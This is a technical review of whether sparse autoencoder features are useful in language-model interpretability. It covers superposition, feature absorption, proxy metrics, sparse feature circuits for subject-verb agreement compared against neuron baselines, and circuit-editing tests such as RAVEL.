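# Are sparse autoencoder features useful? Tests on unlearning, robust classification and feature circuits

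## What sparse autoencoders do and why their features are tested on tasks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these components, called features, look like concepts a person could name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or words that begin with S. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the work on SAEs for language models builds on two 2023 papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

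Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against one. Instead, they use its features on tasks and compare the results with those of other methods.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many SAE experiments, the vector that passes from layer to layer (the residual stream) has 2,304 entries. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token by itself. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of these blocks.

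A single entry of an activation vector is, loosely speaking, a neuron. Trying to find out what each neuron stands for mostly fails. In a small language model, for example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to store five properties of their input in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always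 present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since one active property looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare properties are seldom active at the same time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports a similar arrangement in real language models, where several neurons together mark a compound such as "social security" although each also responds to many other inputs.

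### The encoder, the decoder and the error

If concepts are directions, and only a few are present at any moment, then an interpreter should look for a large set of directions of which each activation vector needs only a few. An SAE carries out this search in two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number per feature, the feature's activation:

f(x) = ReLU(Ex + c)

Here E is a matrix, c is a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a vector vᵢ of length one, and adds up the results together with a constant offset b:

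x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + b

The number of features m usually exceeds the number of entries in x. Bricken and colleagues, working on a layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. Training adjusts E, c, b and the directions to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening its directions and shrinking its activations, without making the activations any sparser. Some later designs, such as the TopK SAE, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Training uses no human labels and no information about what the model later does with x.

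The reconstruction is never perfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore write the decomposition with its remainder:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε(x)

The last term is the SAE error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In their SAEs it made up 1–15% of the variance. Because the equation holds exactly, a researcher can replace x with the right-hand side in the running model without changing anything, and then alter one term.

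For example, suppose x = (3, 2), there is no offset, and the dictionary has three directions, v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder gives f₁ = 1.4, f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 2.5, the reconstruction is 1.4 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 2.0), and the error is (0.1, 0). With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.2 × 3.9 = 0.79. Raising f₁ to 1.5 would make the reconstruction exact but increase the loss to 0.80. Using v₁ and v₂ with activations 3 and 2 would also be exact, with a loss of 1.00. So the penalty favours v₃ over v₂, and the loss is lower with a small reconstruction error than with none.

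Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero, or to its average, while the model runs. Clamping means setting it to some other chosen value. Applied to feature 3, with the error term left in place, the two operations give:

| Operation on feature 3 | f₁v₁ | f₃v₃ | SAE error | Vector the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.4, 0) | (1.5, 2.0) | (0.1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Ablation (to 0) | (1.4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
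| Clamping to −5 | (1.4, 0) | (−3, −4) | (0.1, 0) | (−1.5, −4) |

The later layers then run on the altered vector, and the researcher records how the output changes. An encoder with a ReLU can never produce a negative value such as −5, so negative clamping is a much rougher intervention than ablation. It removes the feature and also pushes the model in the opposite direction.

The SAE's reconstruction error has to be treated the same way in the runs with and without the ablation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) leaves the error out of both runs and compares the ablated reconstruction with the full reconstruction, which in our example are (1.4, 0) and (2.9, 2.0). Comparing (1.4, 0) with the original (3, 2) would attribute to feature 3 a difference of 0.1 that comes from the reconstruction error.

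### Splitting and absorption

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three: one mainly for letters in base64 strings, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, they found many more. This division of one feature into several as the dictionary grows is called feature splitting. It does little harm to someone who knows about it, but it leaves open which dictionary, if any, matches the model's own units.

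Feature absorption is more troublesome. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined a feature in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that activates on tokens beginning with S. The feature detects these tokens well, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 0.81, but it does not activate on the token "short". A feature specific to the word "short" activates instead, and its direction contains part of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers ablated the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. The ablation had little effect when they first removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature's direction.

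This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length one, for "starts with S" and for the word "short", and let x = s + t. Reconstructing x with two separate features takes an activation of 1 for each, a total of 2. A single feature that points halfway between s and t reconstructs x with an activation of √2, about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can merge the two directions and switch the general feature off for that word without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. A detector built on an affected feature will miss cases that the feature's label covers, and ablating the feature will leave part of the concept in place.

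### Why a plausible label is not enough

Training produces features as numbered directions without names. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual labelling procedure. Researchers run a large collection of texts through the model, pick out those on which a feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. A language model then checks the label. In the "fuzzing" test from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), it is given texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes fuzzing and other checks, in which the language model predicts which texts will activate the feature, or how strongly on a scale from 0 to 10.

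Features do better on such checks than neurons, and do well overall. Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team score the interpretability of both without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

Part of that success may come from the choice of examples. The strongest activations are the easiest to describe, and in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* the scores fell significantly when the test used only random text fragments, although features still beat the alternatives. There is a larger gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war in the output, as in "trade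 war" or "bidding war". A label based only on the activating texts would miss this effect. To measure the gap, they amplified features and asked a language model which of three sets of generated text matched the label. For residual-stream features of Gemma-2, the language model picked the right set 49.2% of the time when labels were based on activating texts and 56.5% when they were based on the words that a feature's direction promotes. Guessing would give 33%.

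A feature may also reflect the text rather than the model. An SAE is trained only on activations, which can preserve patterns from the training data even if later layers don't use them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that features from models with random weights got label scores similar to those from trained models in many settings.

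To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on it. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that tracks Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at a high value made the model produce Arabic text. This is good evidence, but it covers only one feature in a one-layer model, and the researchers chose that feature because it was easy to check. Hoang and colleagues found that few features in Gemma-2-2B shift the output in a consistent direction across contexts, even among features with clear descriptions and real effects.

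### Proxy metrics and downstream tests

The easiest properties of an SAE to measure are the two that training already optimises, sparsity and reconstruction. Sparsity is the average number of active features (L0). Reconstruction is the share of the variance in x that x̂ captures, or the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when x̂ replaces x. Researchers use these as proxy metrics because they cannot measure the quality they care about. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would show whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a standard set of SAE evaluations, that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature per vector and still explain nothing.

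In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the proxies on synthetic data whose true directions were known. They made activation vectors with 100 entries by adding together an average of 20 of 3,200 random directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. They then trained four types of SAE to recover the directions. All four captured about 71% of the variance, which would normally pass as decent reconstruction, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all from among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

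On real activations, the same researchers compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones, in which they froze the encoder or the directions at random values or kept the directions close to a random start. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on label quality, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, against 0.72. Directions kept close to their start could still turn by about 37 degrees, so not all of these dictionaries were purely random. Still, a metric that barely separates the two kinds of SAE can't be used to establish that training found the model's concepts. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, adds that new SAE designs build on whichever earlier variant scored best, so a misleading metric can misdirect a whole line of research.

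Because there is no ground truth to check SAE features against, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested them on downstream tasks. They doubt that SAEs capture a true set of concepts and are unsure that one exists, but an imperfect tool might still help with important jobs such as catching deceptive behaviour. The team reasoned that if SAEs are going to help with those jobs one day, they should already make something possible that is hard without them. A downstream task can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability, and it allows SAE features to be compared with other methods. Outperforming those methods would be the best result, but the team would also have been encouraged if SAEs came close while working differently.

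Interpreting the result of such a test requires a comparison with other methods. A baseline is a rival method, often a simpler one, that gets the same task and information. For detecting concepts, the standard baseline is a linear probe, a classifier that computes w·x + a from an activation vector x and labels the concept as present if the result is positive. Training fits the weights w and the constant a to labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A skyline is a comparison method that gets information the tested method lacks, such as the identity of a misleading cue that the tested method has to discover. Its performance gives an idea of how much was attainable.

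The choice of test data also matters. Out-of-distribution data comes from a different source or different conditions than the training data. For example, a detector of harmful requests might be trained on some jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safety training) and tested on new ones. Smith and colleagues thought features might do better on such data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that can use every entry of x.

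Most of this argument has been about three tasks. Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge, such as dangerous biology, from a model by clamping the features that represent it, without damaging the rest of what the model knows. In robust classification, features have to help a classifier ignore a cue that predicts the label in training but should not count, such as a person's gender when the classifier is predicting their profession. Researchers studying feature circuits trace which features and SAE errors cause a particular behaviour, such as the choice between "is" and "are". This task fits the definition of a downstream test least well, because finding a circuit is itself an interpretability goal, but researchers can still measure how much of the behaviour a circuit explains and how many neurons it would take to explain as much.

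## Feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

In interpretability research, a circuit is the part of a neural network that produces one particular behaviour, drawn as a graph whose nodes are internal units and whose edges show which units act on which. Earlier circuits mostly consisted of large components, such as MLP blocks or attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block). These components are polysemantic, so a diagram of them shows where a computation happens but reveals little about what each part contributes. Marks and colleagues instead built circuits from SAE features, which they call sparse feature circuits. Their work appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* had already sketched a feature-based account of how a model closes parentheses. Marks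 and colleagues turned the idea into a general method and measured how much of a behaviour such a circuit can explain.

Their main test behaviour was subject-verb agreement in English. It is easy to score, since the model either prefers the right verb form or doesn't, but picking the nearest noun will not always work. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. They used four types of sentence:

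| Sentence type | Example | Right and wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

### Features and errors as nodes

The first model was Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers and activation vectors of 512 entries. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on it, each with 32,768 features. One covered the embeddings (the model's initial vectors for its tokens), and the other 18 covered the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer.

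They then replaced every activation vector in the running model with its exact decomposition into features and SAE error. Each feature activation at each token position is a node in the graph, and so is each SAE error. Because the graph includes the errors, it still contains everything the model computes, including the parts that no feature captures.

### Measuring what a node does

To find the nodes that matter for agreement, the method compares two inputs that differ only in the number of the subject. One is the clean input, such as "The teacher", and the other is the patched input, "The teachers". The researcher also needs an output measure m. Here it is log P("are") − log P("is"), which is high when the model prefers the plural verb. The indirect effect of a node a is:

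IE = m(x_clean with a set to a_patch) − m(x_clean)

The researcher runs the model on "The teacher", replaces one node's value with the value it has on "The teachers", runs the rest of the model from there, and records how far the preference moves towards "are". The effect should be large for a feature that tracks plural subjects, and close to zero for one that tracks something the two inputs share, because that feature's value barely changes.

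Computing this exactly takes one run of the model per node. The 19 SAEs together have about 620,000 features at every token position, so a short sentence would require millions of runs. Attribution patching estimates the effect from a gradient instead:

IE_atp = (∂m/∂a at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant between the clean and patched values. For a feature, the gradient equals the dot product of the feature's direction with the gradient of m with respect to the vector x. One backward pass gives these gradients for all nodes, so the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of sentences.

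The assumption fails when the output stops responding partway. Integrated gradients, the more careful version, averages the gradient over N points between the two values:

IE_ig = (1/N) × Σ (∂m/∂a at α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) × (a_patch − a_clean)

The sum runs over α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N, and Marks and colleagues used N = 10. (The preprint prints this formula without the factor 1/N, and the conference version includes it.)

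For example, suppose m rises by 1.2 for each unit of a feature's activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. The feature goes from 0 on the clean input to 3 on the patched one. The true effect is 1.2. The gradient at 0 is 1.2, so attribution patching gives 1.2 × 3 = 3.6, three times too much. The ten points of integrated gradients are 3, 2.7, 2.4 and so on down to 0.3. Only the last three (0.9, 0.6 and 0.3) lie on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.36 and the estimate is 1.08. If we swap the two inputs, attribution patching misses the feature altogether:

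| Activation goes from | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.08 |
| 3 to 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.44 |

Integrated gradients takes more compute than attribution patching, because it needs a backward pass for each of the ten points and cannot handle two nodes at once if one is downstream of the other. Marks and colleagues checked both estimates against exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was mostly accurate for features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was clearly better there, so they used it for their circuits.

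Attribution patching can do much worse than this in larger models. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested it on sentences such as "Then, Bob and Anna went to the shop. Bob gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the exact effects, too low to be useful. Their own method, RelP, reached 0.956. Like attribution patching, RelP uses a single backward pass, but it treats parts of the model's nonlinear operations as constants during that pass, which makes the gradients less noisy. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

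### From effects to a graph

The researcher averages each node's estimated effect over many sentence pairs and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Nodes that shift the model towards the wrong verb therefore stay in the graph if their average effect is large enough. All sentences of one type have the same layout, so a feature at two token positions counts as two nodes.

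The next step is to weight the edges. The weight of an edge from node u to a later node d is how much m changes when d changes by the amount that patching u directly causes, with every node between them held at its clean value. If patching raises u by 2, each unit of u directly adds 0.3 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.5 to m, then the edge has a weight of 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3. A second threshold removes the weak edges.

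### Faithfulness and completeness

The effects so far are estimates for single nodes. To test a whole circuit C, Marks and colleagues ran the model on sentences they had not used to find it, with every node outside C set to its average value. Call the resulting average output measure m(C). With m(M) for the intact model and m(∅) for a model in which every node has its average value, the two scores are:

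faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M∖C is everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit works normally, and should be near 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is ablated, so despite its name it should be near 0. For example, if m is 3.0 for the intact model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 1.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is (1.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.5.

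In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, averaged over the four sentence types. Applying the same method to neurons, the researchers needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. In Gemma-2-2B, where they used SAEs released by Google, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. The results for completeness were similar. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, whereas researchers had to ablate hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma to do the same.

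Part of this advantage comes from the sparsity of SAE features. A feature that is inactive on both inputs has an indirect effect of zero, and the Pythia SAEs had on average between 3 and 215 active features per vector, out of 32,768. All 512 neurons of a vector are usually nonzero, so counting nodes favours SAE features. But sparsity alone does not explain why the behaviour depends on so few of the active features.

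The two scores also measure different things. Ablating one step in a chain of computation stops the whole chain, so a very small circuit can score well on completeness while leaving out most of what the model needs. A circuit with a good average score can also miss the most important node on some inputs. *How Do SAE Circuits Fail*, a LessWrong post, examined a circuit for detecting words that start with E and looked at cases where the circuit omitted the model's most important feature for the task. In the vast majority of these cases, the missing feature's direction was nearly at right angles to those of the circuit's main features, so searching for directions similar to those already in the circuit would not have found it.

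Both scores concern nodes only. Faithfulness says nothing about whether the edges are right, and these rest on gradient estimates.

### How much the SAE errors contribute

An error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers, but it counts as one node, like a single feature or neuron. It also has no interpretation. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they repeated the faithfulness test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach.

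This effect is large given that the residual-stream SAEs captured 85–96% of the variance. However, the residual stream carries everything that one layer passes to the next, and the losses add up over six layers. The features alone cannot reproduce the behaviour at full strength.

In the completeness test, however, the model lost its ability to make verbs agree when the researchers ablated a few features and left every SAE error in place. If the errors had contained a usable second copy of the subject's number, the behaviour would have survived. So the features are necessary for agreement in Pythia-70M, though they are not sufficient without the errors, which nobody can interpret. Marks and colleagues also noticed that better SAEs led to circuits in which the error nodes had a smaller share of the total effect, and they suggest using that share to measure SAE quality.

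### Why the measurement starts at layer 2

The faithfulness scores for Pythia-70M leave out layers 0 and 1, the first third of the model. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also ignored the first third of the circuit, on the grounds that early components mostly deal with specific tokens. For example, a circuit found on sentences about parents and athletes will contain early features for those words. If the test sentences are about teachers and doctors, these features are useless, and the circuit lacks features for the new words.

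This precaution is sensible, and it applies to the neuron circuits as well, so it does not obviously favour features. But it narrows the claim, because a faithfulness of 0.5 means that the circuit preserves half of the behaviour from layer 2 onwards. The model has to represent both "parents" and "teachers" as plural subjects, and it does some of this in the layers that the score skips. One could test those layers too by using the same words in new combinations.

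Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which traced agreement in Pythia-1b, a larger model of the same family. They left the first layer's MLP block out of their circuit because ablating it at the subject completely disrupted the model's output. They suspect that this block constructs the information about number and that the rest of the circuit only passes it along.

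### Reading the circuit

A circuit of features should also be easier to understand than a circuit of neurons. To check this, Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. For each feature or neuron, the raters saw the tokens and texts on which it was most active and the tokens whose probability changed most when it was ablated.

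| Units rated | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 with the largest effect on agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 with the largest effect on a classifier of professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features scored higher in every row, and features with large effects scored higher than random ones. The paper calls the raters crowdworkers, but they came from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. According to the paper, a random sample of people would probably have varied more. The raters also tended to describe features by topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammar ("plural nouns"), which is a weakness when the task is grammatical.

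The researchers then annotated one circuit by hand, for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". It has two pathways. In the first, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and later features promote the matching verb forms. The second also starts by detecting the subject's number, but it has other features that detect where the relative clause starts and ends. The model uses these to move the number information to the end of the clause, where it has to choose the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of a noun phrase and stay active on its tokens until it ends, including while the model reads a clause inside it.

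The circuit for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars") looks much the same, and the two circuits share over 85% of their features in both models. They overlap less with the circuits for the other two sentence types. This matches what earlier research on agreement had found by other methods, which makes the circuits more believable but also means this part of the result was not new.

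To keep the annotation manageable, the researchers set the thresholds so that the Pythia circuit had only 86 nodes. Its faithfulness is 0.21. The Gemma circuit has 223 nodes and the same faithfulness. This means that about four fifths of the behaviour from layer 2 onwards is missing when the model has only the annotated nodes. The figure of fewer than 100 nodes for most of the behaviour is an average over four sentence types, and agreement across a relative clause presumably takes more. The high faithfulness scores therefore come from different circuits than the one in the diagram that people can follow. The two-pathway account may well be true of the rest of the computation too, but no one has interpreted that part.

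### Were neurons a fair baseline?

The comparison with neurons depends on what counts as a neuron. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get its output. Marks and colleagues used the entries of the output as their MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the entries between the two matrices are a better choice. Unlike the output entries, these each pass through the nonlinear function separately, which favors individual entries having their own roles.

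They tested this on the same four sentence types in Llama 3.1 8B, which is over a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M. They used 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to evaluate it. With integrated gradients, circuits of middle entries were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, which several of them had developed in parallel with Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, circuits of middle entries were about as small as circuits of features of the MLP output. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B supported the conclusion.

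Yao and colleagues went further with Pythia-1b, reducing agreement across a prepositional phrase to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons respond to the subject, the head carries the information about number to the position before the verb, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb there. Setting these 19 components to their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing their values with those from the sentence with the other subject moved the preference 83% of the way to the other verb. On sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%. Yao and colleagues picked some neurons by hand and pruned others one at a time, and they do not regard the circuit as the complete mechanism. Their scores also don't measure faithfulness, since they never ablated everything outside the circuit across the whole model. Still, such a small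 circuit is strong evidence that agreement can be described compactly without an SAE.

These results remove most of the original case for SAE features based on circuit size. The ratio of 1,500 neurons to 100 features came from a weak baseline. Neither team reran the comparison on Pythia-70M and its SAEs with the better choice of neurons, so there is no directly corrected ratio. Neurons are also more practical because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

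The remaining question is whether features are more readable than neurons, and there is less evidence either way. The neurons that scored 30 to 36 in the ratings included MLP outputs but not the middle entries, so we can't tell from those ratings how readable the better neurons are. Arora and colleagues use automatic descriptions of the middle entries. In a circuit for naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found 257 neurons and selected by hand 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Feature circuits with high faithfulness also have too many features to interpret easily.

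### Circuits for thousands of behaviours

Marks and colleagues chose to study agreement and wrote the sentence pairs themselves. This approach doesn't help find behaviours nobody has thought of, so they also built a pipeline that starts from ordinary text, again with Pythia-70M. It collects places in a large text corpus where the model predicts the next token correctly and with high confidence (a probability above roughly 74% or 90%, depending on the experiment), leaving out cases where the model could have copied a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. It then represents each remaining case by numbers describing the model's internal state, such as feature activations or estimated indirect effects, and groups similar cases into clusters. One version uses the gradients of the model's loss with respect to its weights and clusters 100,000 cases.

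The pipeline treats each cluster as a behaviour and computes a feature circuit for it. Ordinary text has no patched counterpart, so the indirect effect is now the change in m when a node is set to zero, where m is the negative log probability of the correct next token. A feature that appears in several positions counts once, with its effects added up.

In this way the researchers obtained thousands of circuits. One cluster contains sequences that count upwards, such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3". Its circuit combines general features for "the next item" with narrow ones that recognise a repeated pattern around a particular number. Another cluster contains places where the next word is "to", as in "asked us to". Its circuit has two separate mechanisms, one for words that can stand directly before "to" and another for objects that come between the verb and "to". A person looking only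 at the model's outputs would probably have treated these as one behaviour.

However, the researchers picked out and annotated these examples. The circuits in their public collection have no labels, and the paper does not report their faithfulness or completeness. It also does not estimate how many clusters correspond to a real behaviour of the model. Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of clusters and circuits "an important open problem". The pipeline shows that the method takes little enough compute to run thousands of times on a small model, but it is unknown whether the typical result is correct or useful.

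### Is a readable circuit a success in itself?

Finding a small set of units that preserves subject-verb agreement is a task with an objective score, and Arora and colleagues used that score to show that other units do as well as features. But the task is a weak downstream test, because nobody wants such a set for its own sake and finding one doesn't change how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree.

If the goal is understanding, and a diagram with two clear pathways provides it, readers of the diagram should be able to do something that others can't. For instance, they might predict which new sentences will lead the model to choose the wrong verb, and do so better than people who have seen only the model's past answers. Marks and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the agreement circuits. They write that much of their evaluation is qualitative and that dictionaries and circuits are hard to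 evaluate without downstream tasks. For quantitative evidence that the circuits are useful, they point to SHIFT, in which a person reads a classifier's circuit and ablates the features that should play no part in its decisions. SHIFT is scored by the classifier's accuracy.

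## Later tests of features as parts of circuits

Marks and colleagues could not check their subject-verb agreement circuit against a known answer, because nobody knew in advance which internal variables Pythia-70M uses for the task. Other researchers have picked tasks where they can name the variable beforehand, such as the continent a city is in. They then test whether changing some SAE features changes that variable without changing others. If features are the right parts for causal explanations, they should do better than neurons on this test.

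### Editing a known circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". In 2023 Wang and colleagues worked out which attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, produce this answer. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and where it first appears. Later heads use this information to copy the other name instead. Three variables therefore describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name and their order.

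Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a supervised dictionary from these variables. Their direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. To turn Mary into Anna, they subtract Mary's direction and add Anna's. They compared such edits with a full swap, which replaces the activation with one from a prompt that contains Anna. Edits to the other name or the order led to the same next word as the full swap more than 80% of the time. The test is uninformative for the repeated name, because leaving the activation unedited often gave the right result too.

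The researchers then trained SAEs on the same heads, some on prompts of this type and some on ordinary web text. For each prompt, they searched for a limited number of features whose removal or addition would bring the activation as close as possible to the target, whether or not a person could interpret those features. With two to six features, the SAEs trained on the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the other name. The SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 features or more, and the edits discarded nearly everything the features represented. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the task with their directions frozen at random values.

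The features were inefficient for controlling the circuit, which is a poor result for general-purpose SAEs, although Makelov and colleagues did not tune theirs thoroughly. The same SAEs did well on interpretability, and their features helped describe the circuit. Many features matched a particular name in a particular role, and the features' roles agreed with what Wang and colleagues had found for each head.

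SAE features can also miss a cause. One attention head uses both names, and ablating either has about the same effect on the output. SAEs trained with a wide range of settings found features for the other name but few for the repeated name, whose vectors are slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the other name's part of the activations, more features for the repeated name appeared. A circuit built from the original SAEs would have shown only one of two causes that are about equally important.

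### Paris, Tokyo and the facts about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general test of whether features separate variables. Suppose a researcher thinks a set of features represents a city's continent. She runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the features' values. Then she runs it on "Paris is in the continent of", replaces the features' values with the recorded ones, and checks whether the output changes from "Europe" to "Asia". With "People in Paris speak", the same replacement should leave the answer "French" unchanged.

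The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended. The Iso score is the share in which other attributes stay the same, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two. Replacing the whole vector gives high Cause and low Iso, and replacing nothing does the opposite, so either trivial strategy gets a Disentangle score of roughly 50%.

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied the test to four public SAEs. They used 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew, which gave 1,600 replacements for each attribute. They trained a mask to select which SAE features to replace, and did the same for neurons (here, entries of the residual stream). As an estimated upper bound, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions by making these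 replacements during training and adjusting the directions until the outputs are correct.

| Layer and attribute to change | Neurons | DAS | OpenAI SAE | Bloom SAE | Two Apollo SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, country | 71 | 94 | 73 | 43 | 54, 59 |
| Layer 1, continent | 72 | 96 | 73 | 45 | 52, 57 |
| Layer 5, country | 73 | 94 | 70 | 64 | 44, 44 |
| Layer 5, continent | 72 | 96 | 70 | 62 | 39, 40 |

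Three of the SAEs did worse than neurons, and the OpenAI SAE did about as well. Reconstruction error probably explains part of why the three did worse. At layer 1, the Bloom SAE's reconstruction preserved only about half of the model's knowledge of cities, even with no features replaced. But the OpenAI SAE preserved 95% and still had no clear advantage over neurons.

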